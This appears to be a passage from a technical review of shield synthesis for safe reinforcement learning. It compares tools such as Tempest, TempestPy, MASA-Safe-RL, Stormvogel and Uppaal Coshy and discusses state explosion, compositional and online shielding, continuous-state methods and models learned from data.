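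Version 1.11 solved most of the installation problem in September 2025, when Storm (2025) announced that `pip install stormpy` was enough, without installing Storm first. In May 2026, Storm (2026) added ready-made packages of Storm itself for Homebrew and Debian. The current version of both programs, 1.14.0, dates from 20 August 2026. *Stormpy* (Junges and Volk) offers this version in 32 prebuilt packages for Linux and macOS, covering Python 3.10 to 3.15, while the older releases listed there, up to 1.10, have one file each. There is no prebuilt package for Windows, and the Linux packages need a system library from 2021 or later, which older computing clusters may lack.

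Users can now also write the model in Python. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses stormvogel to model a children's board game this way. The central function takes a state and an action and returns every possible next state with its probability. This looks more like Gymnasium's `step` than PRISM code does, but the modeller still has to list all the outcomes and keep the number of states finite.

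Volk and colleagues describe Storm's programming interface as a help to "researchers in various branches of formal methods", which suggests that RL practitioners were not its main audience. By contrast, Tempest's developers, Pranger and colleagues, wrote in an undated notice to students that they wanted their tool to be easy to use in reinforcement learning. They offered master's projects to extend it and listed an interest in C++ programming among the prerequisites.

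Tempest does not yet have this easier installation. Its Python library, TempestPy, is a modified copy of stormpy, but it needs Tempest's own C++ code, which the standard packages do not contain. As of June 2026, the instructions in Pranger's *TempestPy* still began with compiling Tempest from source, and the project had not published any releases.

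## How large an environment can shield synthesis handle?

Even after a user has installed the software and written a correct model, the model may not fit in memory, because the number of states grows much faster than the size of the PRISM file that describes them.

### State explosion

An agent on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 possible positions. If a second object moves on the same grid, the model needs a state for every pair of positions, or 160,000 states. With three moving objects it needs 64 million, and with four it needs 400⁴, or about 25.6 billion. Researchers call this growth state explosion. The modeller can add each extra object with another short PRISM module, so a file that fits on one screen can describe a model too large for any ordinary computer to store.

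The algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, according to a survey by Könighofer and colleagues. Memory grows in a similar way. If every state has four actions with four possible outcomes each, and the computer uses 16 bytes per outcome, half for the probability and half for the number of the next state, each state takes 256 bytes. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can then hold about 62 million states, just short of the number required for three moving objects. Four moving objects would require 6.6 terabytes.

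Most published experiments are far below this limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used environments with between 81 and about 100,000 states. Heck and colleagues computed the minimum risks for their largest model, with 87,000 states, in less than a second, and an absolute shield for it took up about 10 megabytes. By the estimate above, a model several hundred times larger would fit in 16 gigabytes. Size is therefore seldom the obstacle for one agent in a small, fully visible world, but it becomes one when the model includes other moving objects, hidden information or continuous quantities.

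### Explicit-state and symbolic model checking

Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that Tempest can shield only small state spaces, because all its computations use explicit-state models, which list every state and transition individually. The user's PRISM file is a symbolic model, but Tempest expands it into such a list before computing any risks.

A symbolic model checker doesn't need the list. It writes each variable in binary and stores sets of states as decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes/no questions about single bits. It stores identical parts of a diagram only once. On the grid with four moving objects, for example, the agent is in the top ten rows in 12.8 billion of the 25.6 billion states. With rows numbered 0 to 19, a diagram for this set tests four bits of the agent's row number and no bits for the other three objects. The program can then process the whole set in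 a few operations.

How much memory this saves depends on how regular the model is. An absolute shield needs one yes/no answer per state, and large regions often share the same one, but a probabilistic shield needs a number for each state. If every distance from a pursuer gives a slightly different risk, the diagram has few identical parts to share and may take more memory than the list. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking to TempestPy, but it may help absolute shields more than probabilistic ones.

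### How one shield covered a trillion states

Könighofer and colleagues write in their survey that the best shielding methods can handle environments with "billions of states". Pranger and Könighofer both co-wrote it, so they presumably see no conflict between this claim and the limits of their own tool. The survey cites a later version of the Pac-Man study by Jansen and colleagues, whose safety model for a large maze has about 10¹² states.

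Jansen and colleagues avoided building that whole model by building a small one for each position in which Pac-Man has to choose a direction. Their shield covered only the next ten steps, so each small model needed only the states within ten steps of that position. They left out ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The largest maze, with 27 by 25 cells and four ghosts, required 269,426 runs of the model checker and took about five and a half hours on one processor core. A maze of 9 by 7 cells with one ghost took ten minutes.

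The survey's figure therefore describes the whole environment, while Tempest's limit applies to a single model. Jansen and colleagues' individual models had at most about a million states, which an explicit-state checker can handle. But they had to work out how to divide the problem themselves, and TempestPy does not do this for a user who supplies one large PRISM file.

Treating the ghosts separately can underestimate the risk. If one ghost would catch Pac-Man with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, and these events are independent, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. However, each probability assumes that Pac-Man takes the best escape route from that particular ghost. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, he can escape from either one by running towards the other, so both separate risks may be close to zero even though he is almost certain to be caught.

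The shield helped less as the number of ghosts grew. With one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% for the unshielded agent. With three ghosts, the figures were 7% and 1%. With four, neither agent won a game, though the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Calculating each ghost's risk separately may also have contributed.

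### Computing risk during the run

Most of the positions that Jansen and colleagues analysed would never come up in a particular game. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute risks while the agent is running, and only for its next decision. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can choose a direction only at a crossing. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program builds a model of the next crossing and of every route the other snake might take in the meantime. The risks are usually ready when the snake arrives. If the other snake chooses a direction before then, the program can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities.

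With horizons of up to 17 steps, all the timed calculations finished within a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, but the length of the snakes made little difference, even though longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible game positions. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 test games with its shield, compared with 54 for an agent trained and tested without one.

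The method needs enough time between decisions, but the calculation has no guaranteed maximum time. If the agent reaches a crossing before the answer is ready, it must be able to do something safe, such as wait. A factory robot whose tasks take minutes can wait, but a car on a motorway cannot. Könighofer and colleagues expect their online method to fail where every state requires a decision, because there would be almost no time to compute and the models would become too large.

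Shielding slows training in a simulator, because each decision has to wait for the shield's calculations. One of the Snake agents trained for 270,000 steps, which would take 75 hours if the shield needed one second per step. The calculations also have to continue after training, because the agents in most of the experiments came to depend on the shield.

### Splitting a problem with hidden information

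Shield synthesis becomes unmanageable at a much smaller size when the agent cannot observe the full state, because the shield has to judge sets of possible states instead of single states. A model with 37 states has 2³⁷ − 1 such sets, about 137 billion, although the agent will encounter only some of them.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. For example, they cut a grid with hidden traps into four quadrants. The model of each quadrant also includes the cells just across its border, and the calculation stops at those cells. If the goal is in another quadrant, crossing the border towards it counts as reaching the goal. During the run, the agent may take an action only if the shield of every quadrant it might be in permits that action.

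They used the model checker Storm for both the whole models and the parts, and stopped any computation after 100,000 seconds (almost 28 hours). For each task, the table compares the largest model they solved whole with the next larger one, which they could solve only in parts.

| Task | Largest model solved whole | Time | Larger model solved in parts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states | 6,314 s | 401 states | 1,605 s |
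| Refuel | 1,201 states | 816 s | 4,609 states | 860 s |
| Evade | 10,368 states | 1,510 s | 16,391 states | 1,609 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 states | 1,861 s | 49,235 states | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues claim that their 2025 method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. In their table, the environments are between 1.6 and 5 times larger. They also computed a shield for a still larger Evade grid in under three hours, but they could not build the full model and do not give its size. Even the improved limit is low. The Intercept model with 49,235 states could not be solved whole in 28 hours, while Heck and colleagues' fully visible model with 87,000 states took less than a second.

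The researchers chose the divisions by hand to suit the symmetry of each task. They suggest that software could find the divisions by looking for regions with few connections between them, but they have not built such software. Dividing the model also made the shield a little less helpful during learning. Agents with the divided shield succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both succeeded in 95%.

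More seriously, a badly placed border could leave the agent with no permitted action. Carr and colleagues prove that no permitted action leads directly into an unsafe state, but they do not prove that the agent will always have one. Suppose a car drives from one region into another that has a cliff close to the border. The first region's model ends at the border, so its shield lets the car cross at full speed. By the time the second region's shield takes over, the car can no longer stop. To prevent this, the modeller has to know roughly where the danger begins before dividing the model.

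A problem with several agents can also be split by agent. Pranger and Könighofer cite a 2025 method by Brorholt and colleagues that gives each agent its own shield. Each shield guarantees something about its agent's behaviour and relies on guarantees from the others. If each agent on the 20 by 20 grid had to consider only one neighbour, four models of 160,000 states could replace the model of 25.6 billion. Someone still has to find guarantees that are strong enough to prevent accidents but leave every agent able to do its job.

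### Dividing continuous quantities into intervals

The positions and speeds of robots and vehicles vary continuously. Many of these machines are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car changing gear. According to the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues base their shields for hybrid systems on discretization, which divides each quantity's range into intervals and treats each combination of intervals as one state.

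Dividing continuous quantities into intervals causes state explosion again, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 intervals per quantity, three quantities give a million states and six give a trillion. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 quantities (the angle and speed of each joint), so even ten intervals per quantity give 10¹⁴ states.

Using fewer intervals makes the shield less precise. For example, a single state might cover every case in which a car is 6 to 7 metres from a cliff and moving towards it at 2 to 3 metres per second. After two seconds at constant speed, the car could have anywhere from 0 to 3 metres left. Because all these cases share one state, the shield has to brake as if the car were 6 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second. Halving the width of the distance and speed intervals makes the shield more precise but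 quadruples the number of states.

Discretization lets the user keep using familiar finite-state tools, but someone has to ensure the model includes every state the real system could reach from any point in an interval.

### Requirements with numbers in them

Rodríguez and colleagues avoid the grid of intervals by extending the logic. Ordinary temporal logic combines statements that are either true or false. Their version, LTL modulo theories, also allows comparisons between numbers. For a robot that measures the distance d to a wall and chooses a step length u, the requirement could be `G (u < d)`, meaning that every step must be shorter than the distance to the wall. There are infinitely many possible distances, but the requirement depends only on whether the comparison is true, so the synthesis program can replace the comparison with a true/false variable, as long as it tracks when the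 numbers allow that variable to be true or false. If the robot measures 0.8 metres and proposes a step of 1 metre, the shield can shorten it to 0.7 metres.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) used this technique for two navigation tasks with continuous inputs. They note that researchers have proved the synthesis problem decidable for various kinds of requirement, meaning an algorithm will always find the answer. The problem is not decidable for every formula that involves numbers, so the user has to know which kinds are suitable.

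The user also has to know that a safe action always exists. If the robot has to move at least half a metre at each step, no step length is safe when the robot measures a distance of 0.3 metres. A program can find such states in a finite table by checking each row, but it cannot check infinitely many distances one at a time. It has to prove that the requirement is realizable, which means that for every possible measurement, some action meets the requirement now and allows it to be met later. If it is not realizable, the user has to relax it or give the robot another action, such as stopping.

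### Switching the shield on only where it is needed

Corsi and colleagues' shield took less than three seconds to synthesize, but it was slow to use because the program had to check the proposed action against the requirements at every step and, if necessary, calculate a new one. In Particle World, where an agent moves across a plane towards a target while avoiding obstacles, computation took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield as without it. The shield changed only about 5% to 11% of the actions.

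The agents needed shielding. Corsi and colleagues had trained more than 250 agents for this task and picked the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would act dangerously.

To reduce the delay, they looked for situations in which a trained agent needs no shield:

1. A program divides all possible inputs to the agent's neural network into regions and uses samples to estimate which regions are safe.
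2. The verification tool Marabou tries to prove that the network chooses safely everywhere in the regions that look safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 of them in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones, so that the agent can quickly check whether it is in one.

Merging may add some safe situations to the unsafe regions, which adds computing time but does not weaken the guarantee. In Particle World, the shield then had to run in only 29% to 45% of steps, and the computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. In a second task, with a robot that navigates by its own sensors, computing time fell from 4.4 to 4.8 times the unshielded time to 1.5 to 3.6 times. However, the researchers skipped the Marabou proofs there to save time, so they checked the safety of the regions without a shield only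 by sampling.

For Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. The proofs apply only to the network that Marabou checked, so the method suits finished agents and does little for safety during learning. The user also needs expertise in verifying neural networks, on top of the formal expertise needed to write the shield's requirements.

### Proving a rule instead of computing a table

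*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the continuous method that is fastest at runtime but requires the most expert work beforehand. The method uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language that combines a controller's decisions with the differential equations of motion. An expert writes a rule for when an action is allowed and proves that following the rule keeps the system safe.

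Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for T seconds. The last term is the distance it then needs to brake to a stop. For a train moving at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second and acceleration and braking rates of 1 metre per second squared, the train travels 20.5 metres while accelerating and 220.5 metres while braking. The shield therefore lets it accelerate only if the stopping point is at least 241 metres ahead.

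The proof has to cover any number of decisions, so the expert needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every decision and guarantees safety. The invariant that works here is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time. "The train has not passed the stopping point" is too weak, because it is also true of a train one metre away and moving at full speed. A proof assistant such as KeYmaera X can check the argument, but the expert has to supply the invariant.

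Earlier shields of this type needed an accurate model of everything relevant to safety. Feng and colleagues let the expert leave some quantities unknown, such as how well the brakes work, and prove the rule for any bounds on them. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as measurements arrive. If the initial bounds guaranteed only half the braking rate, the train in the example would need 461.5 metres. This distance would fall towards 241 metres as measurements raised the guaranteed rate.

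Measurement noise can make a bound wrong, so the user sets a limit on the probability of such an error. In three of the four case studies, the limit was 10⁻⁷ per episode. Over at least 4,000 training episodes, the total limit for a train was therefore at least 0.0004. This is small, but the guarantee is no longer absolute.

The shielded agents never crashed in any of the case studies. In one based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, unshielded agents crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in later tests. Agents with the adaptive shield, which learned from measurements, earned almost the same reward as unshielded agents (6.6 against 6.7), while agents whose shield had fixed, cautious bounds earned 4.5. In another, a robot had to find a bridge across a river in the dark. It never learned to cross with the fixed bounds, but with the adaptive shield it learned to switch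 on its lamp and search along the bank. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time because the program only had to evaluate a formula and update a few bounds.

A PRISM model of the train with 10 kilometres of track in steps of one metre and speeds from 0 to 50 metres per second has about 510,000 states. Tempest could handle that, and the modeller would not need to find an invariant or write a proof. But the resulting table would apply to only one braking rate, and the modeller would have to round every distance and speed in the safe direction. Feng and colleagues' formula needs no table and covers every track length and braking rate. However, a researcher who found PRISM too specialised would have to learn differential dynamic logic, or find someone who knows it, to get such a formula, and a robot with different equations of motion would need a new proof.

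## What do Python shielding libraries make easier, and what do they leave undone?

Tempest's users had to compile a C++ program, parse its output and write their own code to apply the shield. TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer presented in June 2026, replaces most of that code with a few lines of Python. Other libraries don't use Tempest, and either read the model from the environment or work without a model.

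### TempestPy step by step

For the three-cell world, a TempestPy user would start with the PRISM file and these lines:

```
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="world.prism",
    property='Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]',
)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.15))
```

The factory runs the query and stores the risk of every action in every state. In Tempest, the threshold was part of the query. Pranger and Könighofer moved it to the last line, so a user should be able to try a threshold of 0.15 and then 0.2 while reusing the stored risks.

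The user then writes the translation function and wraps the environment. A Gymnasium wrapper contains an environment and has the same `reset` and `step` functions, so the training code can use it like any other environment. `PreShieldWrapper` gives the learning algorithm an action mask at every step, and `PostShieldWrapper` applies the user's replacement rule. Training then works as usual, for example with the masked version of PPO.

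On its own, TempestPy removes the need for only one of the five inputs, the hook in the training loop. The user still supplies the model, the requirement, the threshold and the translation function.

Installation was also still awkward in June 2026. Users first had to compile Tempest, and the download command in Pranger's instructions had a placeholder instead of a web address. The example code used different names from the paper's code for the factory's inputs, `model_path` and `property_str`, and its method was `compute` instead of the paper's `build`. Someone who follows the paper may therefore get an error on the first line.

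TempestPy's Python module has the same name as the standard one, `stormpy`, so a user who needs both should keep them in separate Python environments. Pranger and Könighofer regularly merge changes from Storm and stormpy into their modified copies, so TempestPy may eventually become as easy to install as the standard stormpy.

### Generating the PRISM model

Pranger and Könighofer also offer MinigridSafe, an extension of the grid-world library Minigrid, for which the user does not have to write a model. Minigrid has no built-in support for random movement or several interacting agents, so they added features that make safety harder:

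- Slippery tiles can push the agent onto a neighbouring tile, with probabilities that the user sets.
- Sticky actions sometimes repeat, which imitates imprecise controls.
- Other actors carry out a list of tasks, such as going to a cell, waiting, moving at random or following the agent.

A single call to `write_prism()` turns such an environment into a PRISM file. This is possible because the user assembles the environment from parts whose rules the library's developers already know. For a tile that pushes the agent east with probability 0.1 when it tries to go north, the library could write a command like this one:

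```
[north] onSlippery -> 0.9 : (y'=y-1) + 0.1 : (x'=x+1);
```

Automatic translation also makes the translation function unnecessary, because the environment and the model come from the same definition and use the same coordinates. A user therefore cannot accidentally swap rows and columns between them. A mistake in the translator would affect many environments, but the developers would need to fix it only once.

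If the environment contains an adversary, the translator produces a stochastic game and treats the adversary as hostile. The shield then has to account for every move the adversary could make, even if the adversary's task list only tells it to walk back and forth. This is safe, but the shield may block routes that the adversary would never have threatened.

The generated files use names for walls, regions and movements, and Pranger and Könighofer hope practitioners will learn PRISM by reading them. Anyone with a different environment still has to write a model, though the two researchers plan translators for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, and PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. Isaac Lab will be much harder to translate than a grid because it relies on a physics engine. PettingZoo's games share a common interface, but each has its own rules.

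### The cliff and the patrol

Pranger and Könighofer tested the whole chain in two MinigridSafe environments. They trained shielded agents with masked PPO and unshielded agents with ordinary PPO, and averaged the results of five runs for each setting.

In the first environment, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On tiles that tilt north or south, it slips in that direction with a probability of 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training.

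The shields achieved this by keeping the agents a minimum distance from the lava. If each slip moves the agent one tile closer, every extra tile makes an accident roughly ten times less likely, so the stricter shield probably kept agents about one tile farther away. A programmer could write such a rule by hand in a few lines, but would have to guess which distance gives a risk of 0.01.

In the second environment, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The agent again earns 1 for reaching the goal, and it loses 1 if the adversary catches it and 0.01 for every step. The shield had a threshold of zero and no horizon. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and their rewards stayed low. The shield allowed for an adversary that could go anywhere, which is more dangerous than one on a fixed route,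 but the agents could still reach the goal.

These results may overstate the benefit of a shield compared with a good reward. The unshielded agents learned with only one size of penalty for getting caught, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap. Hamilton and colleagues found in their spacecraft experiments that a well-designed reward could provide much of the benefit of a shield.

The tool's developers also designed both environments and generated a matching model for each. The experiments show that the software works end to end and that a shield helps when its model is exact. They don't test a shield whose model was written by hand for someone else's environment.

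Pranger and Könighofer write that TempestPy "substantially lowers the barrier to entry", and the steps it removes make this plausible. But they did not measure how long newcomers take to build a shield with or without it, and a user who spends a day compiling Tempest may not notice the improvement.

### Reading the model from the environment

*MASA-Safe-RL*, a library from Imperial College London, installs with `pip` and needs neither PRISM nor Tempest. Its shield is the implementation, mentioned in the first section, of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method. Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025) describe the library as being at a "very early stage".

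MASA-Safe-RL's *FrozenLake Shielding* demonstrates shielding on a standard Gymnasium environment in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. Unlike most environments, FrozenLake contains a table of every possible outcome and its probability, and the wrapper calculates the risks from this table. The library also labels the holes as unsafe by default, so the user only has to choose a safety bound and a few numerical settings.

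If the environment has no such table, the user has to provide one as two arrays. One lists the possible next states for each state, and the other gives their probabilities under each action. For the edge in the three-cell world, the next states are the safe cell, the edge and the lava. Their probabilities are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 for "retreat", and 0, 0.9 and 0.1 for "forward". The user doesn't have to learn a new language, but still has to supply the same information that a PRISM model contains, and needs a program to write it out for thousands of states.

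Users can also shield an environment through an abstraction. MASA-Safe-RL's tutorial *Safety Abstractions Pacman Coins* uses a small Pac-Man maze with 70 coins. Leaving out the coins shrinks the model from up to 4,624 × 2⁷⁰ states, or about 5 × 10²⁴, to 4,624. The tutorial tests the function that translates observations into abstract states by changing one coin in the observation and checking that the abstract state stays the same. This confirms that the function ignores coins, but the modeller must still decide whether coins matter to safety. In this example, the library's developers had already written the function and the transition data.

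MASA-Safe-RL handles requirements through what Goodall and colleagues call a constraints interface. According to the library's *Core Concepts*, a labelling function turns each observation into a set of labels, such as "near_obstacle" and "speeding". A cost function turns those labels into a number. A monitor then tracks what the requirement depends on, such as the total cost so far or whether a forbidden sequence of events has begun.

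For a requirement about the order of events, the user in the shielding example supplies an automaton, a small diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. For example, a rule that a robot must not enter a road after a siren needs three states: no siren yet, siren heard, and violation. The library combines the automaton with the environment model and computes a shield for the result. The user doesn't have to write a temporal-logic formula, but designing the automaton takes similar skill.

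The interface makes it easier to compare shields with other methods. MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints* lists both shielded algorithms and algorithms that learn to keep a cost below a limit, and the two kinds can use the same labels and environments.

### Spending a safety budget

The MASA shield limits the risk of a whole run, whereas TempestPy limits the risk of each decision. The agent starts with a safety budget equal to the highest total risk the user will accept. Before each step, it proposes a probability π(a) for each action a and a budget q(s′) for each possible next state s′. If its current budget in state s is q, the shield requires that

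Σ π(a) × P(s, a, s′) × q(s′) ≤ q

The sum runs over all actions and next states. An unsafe state always counts as 1, and every state's budget must be at least the smallest risk achievable from that state. If the sum is too high for a proposal, the shield changes the proposal to one that satisfies the condition.

In the three-cell world with a limit of 0.15, the agent can walk to the edge without using any of its budget. Retreating uses 0.1, the chance of falling, which leaves 0.05 to cover the 90% of cases in which the agent gets back. Its new budget is therefore 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. A second trip needs 0.1, so the shield can permit it only 56% of the time. An agent that takes every trip it can has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056, which is 0.15. The shield therefore reduces the agent's budget for risks it has already taken, and Könighofer and colleagues object to this.

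The budget also avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' two-room example, where the shield had no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. Here the agent has to request a budget for each room before the coin toss. With a limit of 0.5, it can request 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both.

The drawback is a more complicated learning problem. As MASA-Safe-RL's *Probabilistic Shielding MiniPacman* explains, the wrapper adds the remaining budget to the observation and replaces the action with a list of numbers that specify a preferred action, a fallback, and a budget for each possible next state. On the frozen lake, the agent chooses about six numbers instead of one of four moves. In an example from the same tutorial, three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20, and the budget is 0.10. An agent that prefers the third action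 and names the first as its fallback can take the third at most 44% of the time, whereas TempestPy with a threshold of 0.10 would block it.

*Probabilistic Shielding* describes the wrapper as compatible with any RL algorithm, but standard deep Q-learning would need changes because it picks one action from a single list.

A newcomer also has a lot of theory to learn. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a tutorial given at a conference on multi-agent systems, used MASA for its practical exercises. It had 123 slides and covered Markov decision processes, temporal logic and automata before shields.

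### Rules and sensors in MiniHack

Debot and colleagues' codebase does not use a transition model. It works with MiniHack, a library for building small dungeons from the computer game NetHack. The user writes safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities, and a sensor function that estimates, for example, the chance of lava on each side of the agent. The user can then create and train a shielded PPO agent in three lines of Python.

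The sensor function does a similar job to a translation function, but it only has to describe the agent's surroundings, not identify a complete state. This was especially easy in Debot and colleagues' demonstrations because MiniHack reports which object is on each tile and the sensors never made a mistake, whereas sensors that relied on a camera would make some.

Rules about the surroundings work better than a table of risks when the map keeps changing. In one of the demonstrations, the lava moves between episodes. The rule against stepping into lava applies to all of these maps, while a TempestPy shield applies only to maps that its model covers. A TempestPy user would have to include the map in the model's state or compute a new shield for each episode. If each of 20 tiles may or may not contain lava, there are about a million possible maps. With Debot and colleagues' approach, users can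 add lava or monsters after training and keep the same agent and rules.

But these rules are handwritten, so a monster can still corner an agent that avoids it one step at a time. On the slippery floor of the lava environment, the rules presumably also have to account for where the agent might slip, which means they again need a small part of the model. Debot and colleagues report that their shields made training faster than a penalty did, though their two-page demonstration gives no figures. They describe the codebase as being for "expert users" and offer the general public a website where visitors can change the dungeon and watch trained agents.

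### Writing the model in Python

Stormvogel helps with the part that TempestPy leaves to its users. Its developers, mainly at Radboud University, say that model checkers are efficient but "quite hard to learn and use", and stormvogel is their attempt to change that. The transitions on the edge of the three-cell world would look roughly like this:

```
def delta(state, action):
    if action == "retreat":
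        return [(0.9, safe), (0.1, lava)]
    if action == "forward":
        return [(0.9, edge), (0.1, lava)]
```

Volk and colleagues demonstrate the approach with First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. A die roll determines whether they pick a fruit of a particular type, pick any fruit, or move the raven. The modeller writes the state as a Python class, with one function for the available actions and another for their outcomes. Stormvogel starts at the beginning of the game and calls these functions for every new state until it finds no new ones.

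The model has 90 states with two types of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away. To model the full game, which has four types with four pieces each, the modeller changes only the starting configuration, and the same code produces about 22,500 states.

Programmers can still make modelling mistakes in familiar Python. A roll for a tree that is already empty changes nothing, so a game can go on for any number of rounds. A programmer used to simulators, where a round counter does no harm, could easily store the round number in the state. Every round would then create new states, and the search would never end on its own. Volk and colleagues count rounds with a reward instead, and Stormvogel stops the search when the model reaches a maximum size.

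Stormvogel's *Gymnasium integration* converts FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi into models, so users don't have to model them by hand. Taxi becomes a model with 505 states. All three environments contain tables of their outcomes, like the one MASA reads. Stormvogel cannot convert Blackjack, although it belongs to the same family of simple environments.

Stormvogel then computes the best strategy and can replay it in Gymnasium, but it does not produce a shield. To get one, a user would have to calculate the risk of each action, choose a threshold and write the masking code. The user could not load the model directly into TempestPy either, because TempestPy takes a PRISM file as input.

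### Which inputs each library automates

| Library | Model | Requirement | Threshold | Translation function | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempestPy | user writes PRISM | user writes query | user chooses | user writes | automatic |
| TempestPy with MinigridSafe | automatic | user writes query | user chooses | not needed | automatic |
| MASA-Safe-RL | automatic if the environment has a table of outcomes | ready-made for some environments | user chooses | needed only for abstractions or non-discrete observations | automatic |
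| MiniHack with ProbLog | not needed | user writes rules | not needed | user writes sensor function | automatic |
| Stormvogel | automatic for three environments, otherwise Python | user writes query | user chooses | user writes | user writes |

The hook is the easiest input to automate because Gymnasium environments share one interface. Automatically generated models exist only for environments with a table of outcomes or a fixed set of building blocks, and most of these environments are small grids.

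### Is Tempest the only tool?

Other software besides Tempest can compute shields for probabilistic environments, so Pranger and Könighofer's statement that, to the best of their knowledge, Tempest is "the only available shield-synthesis tool for probabilistic environments" is wrong if taken literally. MASA computes shields from transition probabilities, and its developers were already teaching people to use it in May 2026. Heck and colleagues had released code for their probabilistic shields in April, including a demonstration of how to use it outside their own experiments (*Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"*).

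*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, which handles random events and continuous motion. It is part of Uppaal, a verification program in which users draw a system as a diagram and attach differential equations to it. In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up.

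Coshy divides the ball's possible heights and speeds into a grid of cells. It takes evenly spaced points from each cell (for example, four per dimension, or 16 per cell) and simulates each action from every point until the player's next decision. It records which cells the ball reached, then solves the resulting safety game. The shield is absolute, so it has no risk threshold.

The simulations can miss a rare outcome, so the shield lacks the proof that Tempest's users get. Brorholt and colleagues let users repeat the random simulations more often and check the finished shield with statistical model checking. The number of points per cell also grows quickly with the number of quantities, reaching 4,096 for six quantities at four points per dimension. Coshy's users can train an agent under the shield without writing connecting code, but only inside Uppaal, not in the Python libraries that most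 RL researchers use.

Pranger and Könighofer could defend the narrower claim that, among these tools, only Tempest computes the risk of each action in a stochastic game. Brorholt and colleagues name Tempest as the tool for discrete systems, Heck and colleagues' code accompanies a research paper, and MASA's shielding tutorials cover Markov decision processes but not games against a hostile player.

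## Can the model be learned or generated instead of written by hand?

The Python libraries supply a model only if the environment contains a table of its outcomes or consists of parts whose rules the developers know. Otherwise, a program might learn the model from data, or a language model might write it. Both approaches save the user work, but each requires something else instead.

### Why learning a model is circular

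A shield should be ready before the agent starts to explore, but a program can learn a model only from exploration. In the three-cell world, finding out how often a retreat fails means retreating from the edge many times, and every failure lands the agent in the lava.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a conflict between keeping accidents rare during training and finding a good policy. An agent that avoids every uncertain action never learns which of them are safe. Collecting all the data first and computing the shield afterwards doesn't help, since nothing protects the agent during collection. A learned shield therefore needs a simulator, old records or a controller that is already safe, unless its user accepts some accidents.

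### Learning from the agent's own accidents

Dynamic shielding assumes the least, since it starts without any model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), a program records the agent's actions and observations during training, infers an automaton from these records, and regularly computes a new absolute shield from the automaton. The user still has to supply the safety requirement and a finite set of possible observations.

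The program starts with a separate state for every recorded history, then merges histories that seem to lead to the same situation. In a hot-water tank, for example, two histories may leave the water at the same level. If the same actions have had the same results after both, the program may merge them. Once the agent has opened the valve after the first history and made the tank overflow, the shield also blocks opening it after the second, even if the agent has never tried it there.

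The standard version of this algorithm merges two histories unless the data contradict the merger. With little data, it merges too many and classifies safe actions as unsafe, which stops the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues merge histories only when they share a long stretch of matching behaviour, and their shield permits any action whose result is still unknown. They report significantly fewer accidents during training. But the shield can usually prevent a given kind of accident only after the agent has had one, and the proof applies only to the inferred automaton, which may not match the real tank.

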